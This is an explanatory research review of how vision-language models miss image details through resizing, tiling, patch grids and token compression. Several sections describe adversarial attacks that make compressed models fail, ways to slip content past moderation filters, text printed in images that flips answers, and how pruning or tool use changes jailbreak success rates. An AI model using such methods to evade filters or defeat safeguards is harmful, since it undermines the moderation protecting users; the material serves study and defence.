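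Tiling large photos is expensive. An 8000 by 6000 photo becomes about 4,740 tokens on Claude. Splitting it into nine tiles and an overview would bring the total to about 47,000, because each of the ten images would come close to the same limit. At Claude Opus 5.5's prices, a thousand photos would cost roughly $190 instead of $19. Claude would still shrink each tile a little, so the 20-pixel car would end up about 15 pixels wide, compared with 5.5 without tiling.

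The two-step zoom used about 40% as many image tokens as nine tiles. Zooming only when necessary also saves tokens. Vohra and Xu calculated the result of sending the whole photo first and adding tiles only if the model could not tell or reported confidence below 70. For Claude, this came within 1.4 points of always using tiles and needed 62% to 70% of the tokens. It worked less well for Gemini, because more of its errors were in confident replies.

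### When splitting an image is safe

Cutting up an image can also make a model miss objects it would otherwise have found. Shi and colleagues proved that splitting does not lower the expected share of objects found if no piece shows its contents at a smaller scale than the whole image does and neighbouring pieces overlap by at least one object.

The proof assumes that, on average, a model does no worse at finding an object when the object gets more tokens or has less content around it. Take any object that the model can find in the whole image. Because the pieces overlap, at least one contains the entire object, and it shows the object with at least as many tokens and less surrounding content. The model should therefore find the object in the pieces at least as often as in the whole image. If no piece contains the entire object, or the piece that does gives it fewer tokens than the whole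 image did, a model can satisfy both assumptions and still lose objects.

The assumptions held up fairly well in tests. Shi and colleagues made 40 comparisons on artificial images with eight models. The result was significantly in the predicted direction in 24 of them, and none contradicted the prediction. Four of 89 comparisons in their other experiments did, all with OpenAI models and images larger than the standard test size. GPT-5.6 scored 0.89 on full architectural drawings at 1,600 pixels, but only 0.33 at full size in its high-resolution mode. (The score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed objects and false reports.)

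It is easy to break the first condition by accident. One common method rescales every drawing until its symbols are 44 pixels wide, then cuts it into tiles. This enlarges the symbols on a huge drawing that the service would otherwise shrink, but it shrinks symbols that were already large on a small drawing. On one such small drawing, GPT-5.4 found every symbol when given the whole image but only 75% of them when given the tiles.

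Shi and colleagues also derived a minimum price. For an image of width *W* and height *H* to show every object of size *m* at *S* tokens per side, the pieces need at least

**tokens ≥ (W × H / m²) × S²**

Shi and colleagues recommend 1.5 tokens per side as a safe value for all the models they tested. For the 20-pixel car in the drone photo, that comes to 270,000 tokens. A model that needed only half a token per side would need 30,000. Newer models need fewer tokens per side. On the artificial images, Gemini 3.8 needed 0.76 and Gemini 4 needed 0.29 for the same result, which would cut the minimum number of tokens almost sevenfold.

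Splitting by this rule helped most when objects got few tokens in the whole image. On architectural drawings, the share of symbols found rose from 62% to 90% for Gemini 3.8 and from 85% to 98% for Gemini 4. GPT-6.1 already found 97% in whole drawings. Across all ten combinations of model and data, the split images took 3.1 to 8.6 times as many tokens as the whole ones.

The guarantee covers finding objects but not avoiding false reports, and it applies only to objects that have a single location and fit inside a tile. A word hidden across half of a photo doesn't fit, so using tiles alone could destroy it. A 448-pixel overview would keep the word whole but is probably still too large for the word to be visible.

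### Models that choose where to look

Shi and colleagues also gave four models a zoom tool and let them decide how to search the drawings. On full sheets, GPT-5.6 scored 0.97 with the tool and 0.91 with fixed tiles. It zoomed 11.4 times per drawing on average, and on several sheets it began by cropping the image in a regular grid, much as fixed tiling does. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.95 with the tool and 0.90 with tiles, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

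Gemini 3.8 and Qwen3-VL scored only 0.64 and 0.21. They counted the symbols as accurately as with tiles but gave the wrong positions for many of them, because they made mistakes converting positions in a crop to positions on the sheet. Software can do that conversion reliably, so Shi and colleagues recommend leaving it to the tool.

A model that chooses where to zoom in has to choose from a view that may have already lost the relevant detail. Zooming often works anyway because the surroundings give clues. For example, a model asked about a car can zoom in on the parking lot even if the car is too blurry to recognize. Gemini 3.8 Flash did better with the two-step zoom than with tiles, although about 4% of its replies did not contain a valid region.

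Such clues are missing when nobody knows what to look for. A moderator's question won't mention a tiny watermark in the corner, and someone trying to evade a filter can put harmful content where nothing prompts the model to zoom. Shi and colleagues support this concern mathematically, showing that if an object could be anywhere, even a model that chooses its own views needs a minimum number of tokens that follows the same form as the minimum for tiles. Full coverage with tiles is therefore the better choice for moderation, because zooming saves tokens only when the model can predict where to look.

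### Harmful requests after an image tool

Using an image tool may also affect whether a model complies with a harmful request. Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Think-with-Image Meets Safety* with 202 pairs of harmful questions and images from a public benchmark. The model received the harmful request immediately in one condition, and first used an image tool to solve a harmless visual puzzle in the other. Another language model judged whether the final answer was unsafe.

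The attack success rate fell by about 30% in relative terms. For Qwen3-VL-235B, it dropped from 36.1% to 23.8%. Rates fell for all seven models in the main comparison, by between 17% for Llama-4-Scout and 52% for Gemma-3-12B.

Tian and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations. An earlier text-only exchange left the rate near its original level, at 35.6% to 38.1% for Qwen3-VL-235B. The rate also barely depended on what the tool's picture showed. It stayed between 24.8% and 26.2% when they replaced the picture with an unsafe-looking image, a harmless one or noise.

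They propose that calling the tool shifts the model's internal state in a direction associated with refusing. In Qwen3-VL-8B's internal vectors, they found a direction that separates safe from unsafe answers. Adding it without using the tool lowered the attack success rate from 36.6% to 23.8%. Subtracting it after tool use raised the rate from 24.8% to 31.7%. The direction therefore accounts for part of the effect, at least in this one small model.

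These results don't show that zooming in on a harmful image makes a model safer, because the tool worked only on the earlier puzzle and never touched the image in the harmful request. The attackers also did not adapt to the tool, and Tian and colleagues warn that tools bring new risks, including malicious instructions in their output. A crop that makes a tiny licence plate readable also makes a tiny instruction readable, and nobody has measured whether the extra caution outweighs that risk.

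## Where the patch grid falls

An encoder divides every image into patches 14 or 16 pixels on a side, which creates smaller seams than those between tiles. The grid starts at the top-left corner, regardless of what the picture shows at the dividing lines. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered yes when asked whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies, but no after the picture was moved two pixels to the left.

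### Why a small shift changes the tokens

Suppose an encoder cuts a row of pixels into patches of 16. If the row moves 16 pixels to the right, each patch's contents move intact into the next patch, and the patch projection outputs the same vectors one position later. If the row moves one pixel, every patch loses a pixel at one end and gains one at the other, so the vectors change wherever the picture has detail. *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant* (Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues, 2023) proved that shifts of a full patch or more only repeat the patches that shorter shifts produce. A grid of 16-pixel patches can therefore fall on a two-dimensional picture in 16 × 16 = 256 ways, and a grid of 14-pixel patches in 196.

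A network is *shift-equivariant* if moving the input moves the output in the same way. *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (2023) finds that the layers of a vision transformer that process each token separately have this property, but the division into patches and the positional encodings, which mark where each patch lies, do not. Dividing the image into patches breaks equivariance because it samples the image in steps of a whole patch. Merging patches into tokens adds a second, coarser grid, so in a model with 32-pixel tokens, only shifts by multiples of 32 pixels keep the same patches together.

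A single patch vector can hold a lot of detail, as the AllSpark Team's test with fine stripes showed. But right after the patch projection, it contains no information about the neighbouring patches. If one patch is plain red and the next plain blue, neither vector records the edge between them, and later layers have to compare the two vectors to find it.

Those later layers do not cancel out the effect of a shift. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) found that shifting an image by one pixel significantly changed the final representation of about 40% of test images in leading encoders such as OpenCLIP and DINOv2.

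### Coloured grids that line up with the patches

Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Steal the Patch Size*, built images in which the position of the grid matters as much as possible. They drew squares of six by six cells, gave each cell one of eight colours at random, and asked models for the size of the grid. They then varied the cell width *D*. With *P* as the patch size, accuracy fell sharply whenever

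**D = kP, for k = 1, 2, 3, …**

They call this *patch-size matching*. Both widths are measured after any resizing. With 14-pixel patches and 56-pixel cells, each cell holds exactly four by four patches, so every patch has a single colour. With 60-pixel cells, all the inner edges run through patches, which contain two or more colours.

| Model | Cell widths where accuracy dropped | Patch size |
|---|---|---|
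| Claude 3.7 and 4.5 | 28, 42, 56, 70, 84 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | around 42, 56, 70, 84, 98 | 14 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 48, 64, 80 | 16 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 32, 48, 64, 80 | 16 |

Qwen's published settings confirm its patch sizes. For Claude and GPT, Hu and colleagues inferred the size from the drops. They used 1,200 images per cell width and checked how often such a regular pattern would appear by chance, using random reshuffling. For GPT-4.1-mini, the probability was about 1 in 10,000.

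Resizing, rather than alignment, could explain Qwen3-VL's drops on the six-by-six grids, though two other results make this unlikely. If Qwen3-VL rounds each side of an image to a multiple of its 32-pixel tokens, as the Qwen processor normally does, a six-by-six grid keeps its original size only when *D* is a multiple of 16, so the aligned grids would also be the only ones not resized. But GPT-4.1-mini's drops kept their 16-pixel spacing with five-by-five and seven-by-seven grids, whose sides are not always multiples of 32 when the cells are aligned. GPT-4o, which appears to resize every image to one fixed size, had no regular drops until Hu and colleagues placed the grids on a blank canvas of constant size, so that each grid was scaled by the same factor. Drops then appeared at the predicted widths.

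Hu and colleagues tested no Gemini model and none of the newer Claude, GPT or Qwen models in use in late 2026. Claude still uses 28-pixel tokens, which would be consistent with 14-pixel patches merged two by two, but we can't infer from this whether current versions miscount the same grids.

### Whether the edges are really erased

Hu and colleagues write that tokenization "erases" the edges. This is true of each patch on its own, but not of the patches together. For a patch of uniform colour, with red, green and blue values *R*, *G* and *B*, the patch projection gives

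**v = R·u₁ + G·u₂ + B·u₃ + c**

where each **u** is the sum of the projection's weights for one colour channel and **c** is a constant. Red and blue patches would get the same vector only if these sums happened to cancel, for example because the projection responded to nothing but contrast within a patch. An encoder like that could not distinguish a plain white patch from a plain black one. In general, then, the vectors on the two sides of an edge differ, and a model could locate the edge by comparing them.

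Alignment removes the easier cue, a patch that contains the edge itself. The drop in accuracy at 48 pixels suggests how much Qwen3-VL relies on this cue. A 48-pixel cell is three patches wide but one and a half merged tokens wide, so three of the five inner lines in each direction run through the middle of tokens. Accuracy fell even though those tokens combine patches of different colours.

### How far the encoder is at fault

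In *Grid2Matrix*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether the encoder keeps the colours. They showed models coloured grids of 512 by 512 pixels, assigned a number to each colour, and asked for the grid as a matrix of numbers. They also trained probes to read the same grids from the encoders' output, before any merging. The table shows the share of cells read correctly when the grids had three colours, where guessing would score 33%.

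| Grid | What read it | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | full model | 70% | 98% |
| 9 × 9 | full model | 40% | 65% |
| 12 × 12 | full model | 35% | 36% |
| 20 × 20 | encoder probe | 99.9% | 100% |
| 32 × 32 | encoder probe | 100% | 100% |
| 48 × 48 | encoder probe | 72% | 99% |
| 64 × 64 | encoder probe | 55% | 69% |

In the 32 by 32 grid, each cell covers exactly one patch in both models (patch-size matching with *k* = 1), so no patch contains an edge. The probes still recovered every cell's colour, so the encoders had kept that information. But the full models were already close to chance on a 12 by 12 grid, whose cells are more than twice as wide.

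The comparison favours the probes, which were trained on 8,000 grids and used encoder output resized to one position per cell, while the models had only a written instruction. The models also had to write out the whole table without losing their place, and Zhang, Li and colleagues found signs that this was much of the problem. Accuracy generally fell towards the right and bottom of the grid, the parts a model writes later. Using ten colours instead of three made the probes less accurate but raised Qwen's score on 6 by 6 grids from 70% to 82%, perhaps because more varied rows make it easier to keep track of position.

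The size of the language model also matters. Qwen3-VL-32B uses the same type of encoder as the 8B version, but it read 62% of the cells in a 12 by 12 grid, while the 8B version read 35%. Newer commercial models also did better than the small open ones. GPT-5.2 transcribed 94% of 12 by 12 grids without an error, and Gemini 3 Pro transcribed all of them. On 20 by 20 grids, GPT-5.2 fell to 0% and Gemini 3 Pro to 47%.

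When cells are at least one patch wide, then, the two open models fail mainly in the merging step or the language model, not in the encoder. The experiment cannot separate the merging step from the language model. Hu and colleagues' dips occurred with cells at least two patches wide, so they probably have the same cause, but nobody has run probes on their counting task.

The encoder does lose information when cells are smaller than a patch. It also has fixed blind spots, where the probes made more errors whatever the grid size or number of colours. In Qwen's encoder, many of these spots were already present before it was combined with a language model, though the later training raised the probe's accuracy on 32 by 32 grids from 75% to 100%.

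### Three results that seem to conflict

Hu and colleagues found that models count cells worse when the edges line up with the patches. Zhang, Li and colleagues found nearly the reverse for reading colours. Their probes did better on 32 by 32 and 48 by 48 grids than on slightly larger or smaller ones, because more of the cells line up with the patches. Cells inside a single patch were the easiest to read, and accuracy fell as cells touched or crossed more patch boundaries.

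The exception was the 64 by 64 grid, which is aligned with the patches but scored lower than some grids of similar size. At that size each patch holds four cells, so every cell touches two patch boundaries. A grid of 62 or 65 cells per side has some cells that cross boundaries, but others lie inside a patch without touching its edges, and these raise the average.

In *Exploring Perceptual Limitation of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) moved short numbers, each small enough to fit in one patch, across a white image. Four of the five models they tested read the numbers better when a vertical patch boundary cut through them. The difference was about 10 percentage points for Qwen-VL-Chat, which read the numbers almost perfectly overall. The exception was Fuyu-8B, which has much larger patches of 30 by 30 pixels.

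The three tasks need different information. Counting cells requires finding their edges, so a patch that contains an edge is a direct cue. Reading a cell's colour requires a patch that is mostly that colour, so an edge in the patch makes the task harder. A number split across two patches gets two vectors instead of one, which may preserve more detail about the shapes of its digits.

The direction of the cut also matters for text. With horizontal boundaries, only LLaVA-1.5 clearly benefited. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, a vertical cut splits at most one digit, while a horizontal cut splits them all. Second, the patches on either side of a vertical cut are adjacent in the token sequence, while those above and below a horizontal cut are a row apart, which is 24 patches in LLaVA-1.5.

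This explanation fits all three results, but no study has tested it by running all three tasks on the same model. The text experiment used models from 2023, and the colour result comes from probes rather than the models' answers. Predicting an error requires knowing the task as well as where the grid falls.

### Padding and position in the image

Schild and de Melo placed each of a set of ordinary benchmark images on a white canvas, either in the centre or in the top-left corner. In a model that does not resize images, the top-left position leaves every patch of the original image unchanged, while centring can move the patch boundaries. If the patch grid were the main influence, the model should do better when the image is in the top-left corner.

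Schild and de Melo enlarged the canvas in both directions and measured the share of initially correct answers that stayed correct, averaged over canvas sizes. In all ten models, this share was lower when the image was at the top left than when it was in the centre. The difference was 0.4 to 2 percentage points in nine models and 8 points in LLaVA-1.5, which shrinks the whole canvas. Schild and de Melo conclude that the models have learned to expect content in the centre, and this seems to outweigh any benefit from an unchanged grid.

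The shape of the canvas mattered more. Nine of the ten models kept fewer correct answers when the canvas was extended in one direction than when it was extended in both, even though a one-way extension adds fewer tokens and so should dilute attention less. For centred images, Pixtral-12B kept 52% of its correct answers with a one-way extension and 71% with a two-way one, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept 86% and 87%. Schild and de Melo attribute this to positional encodings that work poorly for unusually long or tall images. The white area itself does not seem harmful, because models did better when it replaced irrelevant parts of a picture.

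A model's score can depend on where something appears in the image, even when the local patches look the same. Zhang, Hu and colleagues put small numbers at the same point within each block of patches, so that only their location in the image changed. Qwen-VL-Chat's score was almost perfect in most locations, but it differed by 58 points between the best and the worst.

### Ordinary photographs and safety

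Small shifts also change answers about ordinary photographs. Rosenfeld and colleagues moved images sideways by 4 to 16 pixels, reattaching the strip pushed off one edge to the opposite edge. A single shift changed 4% of answers in LLaVA-1.5 and 5% to 8% in four other open models. Across these five models, at least one of the eight shifts changed the answer for 11% to 24% of images. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were no more stable, at 19% and 17%, although some of their changes may reflect random variation in the commercial services.

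*Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rate of 17% for the newer but small Qwen3-VL-2B. In total, 694 correct answers became wrong and 618 wrong ones became correct, so average accuracy would hide most of the instability.

These results do not isolate the effect of the patch grid. None of Rosenfeld and colleagues' shifts was a multiple of 14 pixels, so Qwen2.5-VL never received a shifted image with its original patches intact. The wrapped strip also changes the picture slightly. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, at least one shift changed the answer to 31% of counting questions and 31% of questions about text, but only 14% of questions about the overall scene.

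None of this research shows that the position of the patch grid has let a harmful image past a safety filter or hidden an instruction from a model. The strongest effects come from coloured grids and isolated numbers. Photographs rarely have flat colours whose edges all fall on multiples of 14 or 16 pixels. Tables, forms and screenshots are more like the coloured grids, and Zhang, Li and colleagues name them as practical concerns but did not test any.

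There is still a plausible risk that someone who can submit an image repeatedly could try different shifts until a filter gives the desired answer. The rates for ordinary questions suggest that this might sometimes work on borderline images, while clear violations may be more stable. However, the model's stated probability changed by a large amount when the butterfly answer flipped, so that flip did not happen because the model was close to undecided.

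Visible text was a much larger danger than shifts in the same experiments. Rosenfeld and colleagues printed short phrases on the images, such as an instruction to answer "No". At least one phrase changed GPT-4o's answer for 92% of images, compared with 19% for the shifts.

### Designs that depend less on the grid

Rojas-Gomez and colleagues solve this by choosing the grid based on the image's content. Their encoder tries every possible offset, scores the resulting patches by the strength of their vectors, and keeps the offset with the highest score. A shifted copy of the image produces the same candidate patches, so the encoder selects the same ones. They made similar changes to the later layers that group or merge tokens.

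In four image classifiers, the new designs raised the share of image pairs that got the same label under wrapped shifts from between 87% and 90% to almost 100%. Under ordinary shifts, which bring in new content at the border and are the kind that matter in practice, the share started between 92% and 94% and rose by less than one percentage point. The new designs also processed 10% to 20% fewer images per second.

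Convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, do not fully solve the problem. CvT-13, a vision transformer that includes them, was about as sensitive to shifts as the other three classifiers before Rojas-Gomez and colleagues modified it. Overlapping patches should help with patch-size matching in particular, because an edge between two patches would lie inside a third. Hu and colleagues recommend convolutional patch layers as a defence but did not test them.

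*Alias-Free ViT* (2025) applies the principle behind anti-aliased resizing inside the encoder, smoothing the signal before each step that reduces its resolution. The final design is approximate because a mathematically exact version performed significantly worse. Shifman and Weiss found that models designed to withstand wrapped shifts could still be fooled by realistic one-pixel shifts 11% of the time. Their own method reduced the rate for leading models to below 5%, but lowered accuracy by about 1%.

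All these measurements come from vision models without a language model attached, so the effect on a multimodal model's answers is unknown. Schild and de Melo suggest training encoders with randomly shifted patch grids, and Hu and colleagues suggest randomizing the preprocessing, but neither team tested its proposal.

An application can already send a model several slightly shifted copies of an image and treat disagreement among the answers as a warning. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 79% of questions correctly overall, but 88% of those where no visual change altered its answer. Each extra copy adds a full set of image tokens, and a consistent answer can still be wrong.

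## Discarding and merging tokens after encoding

Some systems shorten the list of visual tokens after the encoder produces it, so a detail can survive resizing, tiling and patching and still not affect the answer. LLaVA-1.5, the open model used in most of this research, turns a 336 by 336 pixel image into 24 × 24 = 576 tokens, and in a typical photo many of them cover only sky, wall or road. *Token compression* drops or merges such tokens to save computation. This usually reduces accuracy on ordinary questions only slightly, but if it drops the one token that shows a small, decisive object, it creates a blind spot even though the encoder captured the object.

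### How compression chooses what to keep

Mergers such as Qwen's already reduce the number of tokens by joining each 2 by 2 block of patches, regardless of its content. *A Comprehensive Study on Visual Token Redundancy* (2025) separates such fixed transformations from three families of content-dependent methods, which rely on attention scores, similarity between tokens, or the user's question.

A toy example shows how the choice of method matters. Suppose a street photo has 12 tokens, a compressor can keep only four, and the user asks whether the car can continue driving. The table shows each token's share of the encoder's attention, using made-up numbers.

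| Token | Share of attention |
|---|---|
| Bus, front | 0.22 |
| Bus, middle | 0.18 |
| Bus, back | 0.15 |
| Shop sign | 0.12 |
| Red traffic light | 0.07 |
| Patch of road | 0.06 |
| Six patches of sky and wall | 0.20 in total |

A method that ranks tokens by attention keeps the bus and the shop sign but drops the traffic light, which ranks fifth, so the language model receives nothing to show that the light is red. A method that selects for diversity would treat the three bus tokens as near-duplicates and keep only one, leaving room for the light. Merging would average the light's token with similar ones instead of dropping it. If those were three patches of sky, the light would make up a quarter of the merged vector, and its colour might be lost.

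A compressor guided by the question would probably prioritize the light, since the question is about driving on. As with zooming, this works less well when the question does not mention what matters. *VisionTrim* (2026) also warns that giving the text too much weight can cause hallucinations and disrupt conversations with several turns. For example, if the user next asks what the shop sells, the compressor may already have discarded the sign.

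### VisionZip and FastV

VisionZip compresses the image tokens before the language model receives them. *Still There, No Longer Seen* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works on LLaVA-1.5 with a budget of 64 tokens. VisionZip keeps the 54 tokens that receive the most attention inside the encoder and merges the other 522 into 10 "contextual" tokens, built around samples spread evenly over those 522. It does not use the user's question in either step. Each contextual token stands for about 52 patches on average, and a small object that misses the top 54 is only one of them.

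FastV removes visual tokens inside the language model. According to *Are We Using the Right Benchmark* (2025), it was the first method to compress visual tokens in multimodal models. It lets all of them through the first two layers, then ranks them by how much attention they receive there and removes the lowest-ranked ones. *RedundancyLens* (2025) reports that this greatly reduces computation without hurting performance. If a 32-layer model keeps 20% of its visual tokens after layer 2, each layer processes an average of (2 + 30 × 0.2)/32 = 25% of the original visual tokens.

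Every token takes part in the first two layers, so the remaining tokens may have absorbed some information from those that FastV removes. FastV also takes the question into account, because it uses attention from the text. But neither method lets the model recover a discarded token if it would be useful in a later layer.

### Failures that only compression causes

In the toy example, the model misses the light even without an attacker. Now suppose the budget is five tokens, so the light is just kept, with a share of 0.07 against 0.06 for the patch of road. An attacker then alters the road too slightly for a person to notice, which raises its share to 0.08. The road now ranks fifth, and the light is dropped. The light itself is unchanged, so a model that receives all 12 tokens still answers correctly.

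Li, Zhang and colleagues call this a *compression-specific failure*. The model answers the original image correctly both with and without compression. It also answers the altered image correctly with all tokens, but it answers wrongly after compression. They measure how often this happens as

**failure rate = (altered images right with all tokens and wrong after compression) / (original images right both ways)**

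Only a paired test, which runs the same altered image with all tokens and with compression, can detect failures that occur only with compression. Suppose a model answers 100 images correctly both ways, and after an attack it gets 80 right in each run. The same 20 images may have failed in both runs, in which case compression made no difference. Or 20 images may have failed only with all tokens and a different 20 only with compression. Average accuracy is the same in either case. A developer who tests the model with all tokens and then deploys it with compression would miss every failure that occurs only with compression.

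Li, Zhang and colleagues built an attack called CIRA to cause such failures deliberately. It lowers the ranking of important tokens while trying to leave their contents unchanged, and it alters each colour value by at most 4 of 255 levels. The attacker needs access to the vision encoder, which is often public, but doesn't need to know the language model, the question, the compression method or the exact budget. The team tested CIRA on LLaVA-1.5-7B with 1,000 image–question pairs from each of three benchmarks, using four compression methods and four budgets.

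On average, 20.35% of the images failed only after compression. This share rose from 12.04% when the compressor kept 192 tokens to 28.78% when it kept 32. With all tokens kept, the attack broke 6.92% of the answers that had been right.

The average rate also varied by method, from 15.0% for VisPruner, which gives half its budget to diverse tokens, to 32.0% for PruMerge, which picks representative tokens by attention and merges similar tokens into them. FastV averaged 16.2% and VisionZip 18.2%. Merging tokens instead of discarding them outright therefore does not guarantee protection.

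### Evidence that the choice of tokens is responsible

A model could also fail on an altered image after compression because the attack damaged the contents of the remaining tokens, and a model with only a few tokens might be less able to compensate for the damage. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested this by changing which tokens VisionZip kept, while leaving the altered image and the number of tokens the same. They used failures from VEAttack, an older attack that damages the encoder's output in general.

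A targeted swap of 7.5% of the individually kept tokens for discarded ones corrected 42.0% of the failures, compared with 17.4% for random swaps of the same size. With a budget of 64 tokens, 54 of which were kept individually, this meant exchanging 4. Bringing back useful tokens without choosing which ones to remove corrected 33.4%, and removing unhelpful tokens without choosing their replacements corrected 28.0%.

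Since nothing else changed, the swaps show that the choice of tokens can decide the answer, but not that it explains every failure. Over half the failures remained after the swaps. The team also knew the correct answer when choosing the swaps, so some may have compensated for other damage instead of undoing the original mistake. Random swaps corrected about one in six failures, so some of the wrong answers must have been close to right.

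In *Less Is More — Until It Breaks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added random noise to images and compressed the resulting tokens in two ways, using either the ranking computed from the noisy image or the ranking from the clean image. The clean ranking restored most of the lost accuracy on LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL, because the noise had changed the tokens' ranking but left them usable.

### Four attacks with different access

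Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also designed an attack, CAA, for an attacker with full access to the model and its compressor. It raises the rank of unimportant regions until they displace the important ones. With FastV on LLaVA, for example, it lowered accuracy on questions about which objects are present from 97.8% to 92.0% when the model kept all tokens, and from 88.4% to 36.3% when the tokens were compressed. A second version needs no access to the target model. The attacker prepares the image on a different open model and adds a patterned border, whose tokens displace those of the picture.

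*On the Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models under Visual Token Compression* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents CAGE, an attack that concentrates its changes on the tokens most likely to survive compression. Unlike the other attacks, CAGE is not designed to preserve the uncompressed model's answers. *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents FATA, the most recent alternative to CIRA. FATA draws attention away from important tokens while keeping their vectors close to the originals.

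The table compares the results each team reports for its own attack. The "accuracy gap" is the share of normal accuracy a model keeps with all tokens, minus the share it keeps after compression.

| Attack | Attacker's access | Largest change (of 255 levels) | With all tokens | After compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRA | vision encoder | 4 | 6.9% of right answers lost | 20.4% of images fail only here |
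| CAA | whole model and compressor | 32 | 92% of accuracy kept | accuracy gap of 47.6 points |
| CAA, transferred | a different open model | 16, unlimited in the border | 81% to 89% of accuracy kept | accuracy gap of 30.0 points |
| CAGE | vision encoder | 2 | accuracy on text in photos falls from 57.5% to 26.5% | falls from 53.4% to 18.9% (64 tokens) |
| FATA | vision encoder | 2 | 96.3% of accuracy kept | 22.1% of images still right with all tokens fail |

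Most of CAGE's damage also occurs without compression. On questions about text in photos, it lowered scores by 31 points with all tokens and 34.5 points with 64 tokens. On the other two benchmarks, it lowered scores slightly less after compression than before. CAGE always did more harm than VEAttack, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues use to show that testing a compressed model with attacks designed for the full one overstates its robustness. This result doesn't show that compression caused the failures.

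The teams also retested one another's attacks and got very different results. CAA had an accuracy gap of 47.6 points, but in Li, Zhang and colleagues' tests its rate of compression-specific failures was only 3.24%. The measures differ, but the more likely reason is that their tests let CAA change each value by only 4 levels instead of 32. CAA's failure rate was just as low with FastV, the method used in the example above.

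For CAGE, Li, Zhang and colleagues report a rate of 5.92%, while Yan and colleagues report 43.1%. Part of the difference comes from the denominator. Li, Zhang and colleagues divide by all images, while Yan and colleagues divide by only those that the model still answers correctly with all tokens after the attack. If an attack breaks 60 of 100 images outright and 16 of the remaining 40 fail after compression, the first method gives 16% and the second gives 40%. Converting CAGE's 5.92% this way gives only about 12%, so most of the difference must come from elsewhere. Yan and colleagues also compressed more heavily and chose questions that the model could not answer without the image.

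By the same conversion, CIRA's 20.35% becomes about 22%, almost the same as FATA's rate. The match is partly a coincidence. When Yan and colleagues removed the part of FATA that targets attention, leaving it only to try to preserve the important tokens, 14.5% of images still failed after compression. So in their setup, an alteration that doesn't target the ranking still breaks many answers, and targeting attention adds about 8 percentage points. In Li, Zhang and colleagues' tests with VisionZip, the corresponding step raised the rate from 3.7% to 18.2%, although CIRA was allowed twice as large a change.

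Yan and colleagues also tested versions of FATA adapted to newer models, and measured failure rates of 46.4% on Qwen3.5-9B and 40.4% on InternVL3.5-8B. These tests kept only a ninth or an eighteenth of the tokens. Compression that heavy lowered Qwen's accuracy from 89.6% to 65.1% even on unaltered images, so a developer would probably not choose it. When Qwen kept a third of its tokens, the attack lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, compared with 0.6 points when it kept all of them.

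All four attacks make models answer ordinary questions wrongly. None of the teams tested whether a harmful picture could get past a compressed moderation model, which would be the most direct form of evasion.

### Defences of the ranking

Li, Zhang and colleagues' defence uses the sensitivity to small shifts described in the previous section. It makes three extra copies of the image, each shifted by 7 pixels (half a patch), one horizontally, one vertically and one in both directions. It ranks the tokens in all four versions and keeps those with the best average rank. Tokens that matter in the original image tend to rank high in every version, while tokens that an attack has pushed up the ranking tend to drop when the image is shifted.

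Against the standard attack on VisionZip, the defence lowered compression-specific failures from 18.22% to 3.39%. When the attacker knew about the defence and designed the altered image to work in all four versions, the rate was 12.70%, compared with 17.04% for the same adapted attack without the defence. The defence therefore prevented about four-fifths of the failures when the attacker did not expect it, but only about a quarter when the attacker did. It also has to compute rankings for four images instead of one.

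Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried two simpler changes on VisionZip. One ranks tokens lower if their attention varies when noise is added, and the other picks tokens partly at random from a larger pool. With 64 tokens, the first raised accuracy under CAGE on general questions about photos from 43.0% to 48.4%, and the second raised it to 46.6%. Accuracy without an attack was about 69%. The team says the gains were small because the most stable tokens often show plain background, which is of little use for answering questions. Selecting tokens for diversity often held up better than selecting them by attention, because CAGE mainly exploits attention, but it gave lower accuracy on unaltered photos with text.

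Removing suspicious regions has a similar drawback. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues blanked out the regions that the attacked model ranked highest, CAA's accuracy gap fell from 57.6 to 16.2 points. But accuracy on unaltered images also fell from 97.7% to 85.0%, even without compression, because the highest-ranked regions usually contain what the question is about.

Detectors have had mixed results. Yan and colleagues tested three, with each one's threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 5% of harmless images. A detector that compares a model's predictions before and after simple image changes caught 2.4% of FATA images. Another, which tracks activations through the encoder and the language model, caught 49.7%, but the team fitted it on examples from a closely related attack, so it may do worse against an unfamiliar one.

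### When pruning changes refusals

Compression can also affect whether a model refuses a harmful request. In *Understanding and Mitigating Token-Pruning-Induced Vulnerabilities in VLMs*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B with three sets of jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model ignore its safety training. The attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time with all tokens. The rate rose to between 59.8% and 63.2% with six methods that discard the three-quarters of tokens rated least important. It was 52.7% when the team discarded the same share at random, so the smaller number of tokens cannot explain the increase.

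Wang and colleagues blame the loss of background. A model's attention to the image is divided among the available tokens, so removing some of them increases the share of the rest. If *S* is the weight on tokens with harmful content and *N* the weight on all the others, the harmful content receives

**share = S / (S + N)**

With S = 2 and N = 6, the share is 25%. It doubles to 50% if pruning removes mostly background and N falls to 2, but stays at 25% if random pruning halves both S and N. The success rate rose from 58% to 65% when the team made attention more concentrated without removing any further tokens, which supports this account.

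The proposed repair, *Safety-Aware Pruning*, finds kept tokens that look harmful and receive a lot of attention. It then restores some of the discarded background tokens and shifts attention towards them. Across five pruning methods, it lowered the attack success rate by up to 62% with little effect on speed or accuracy.

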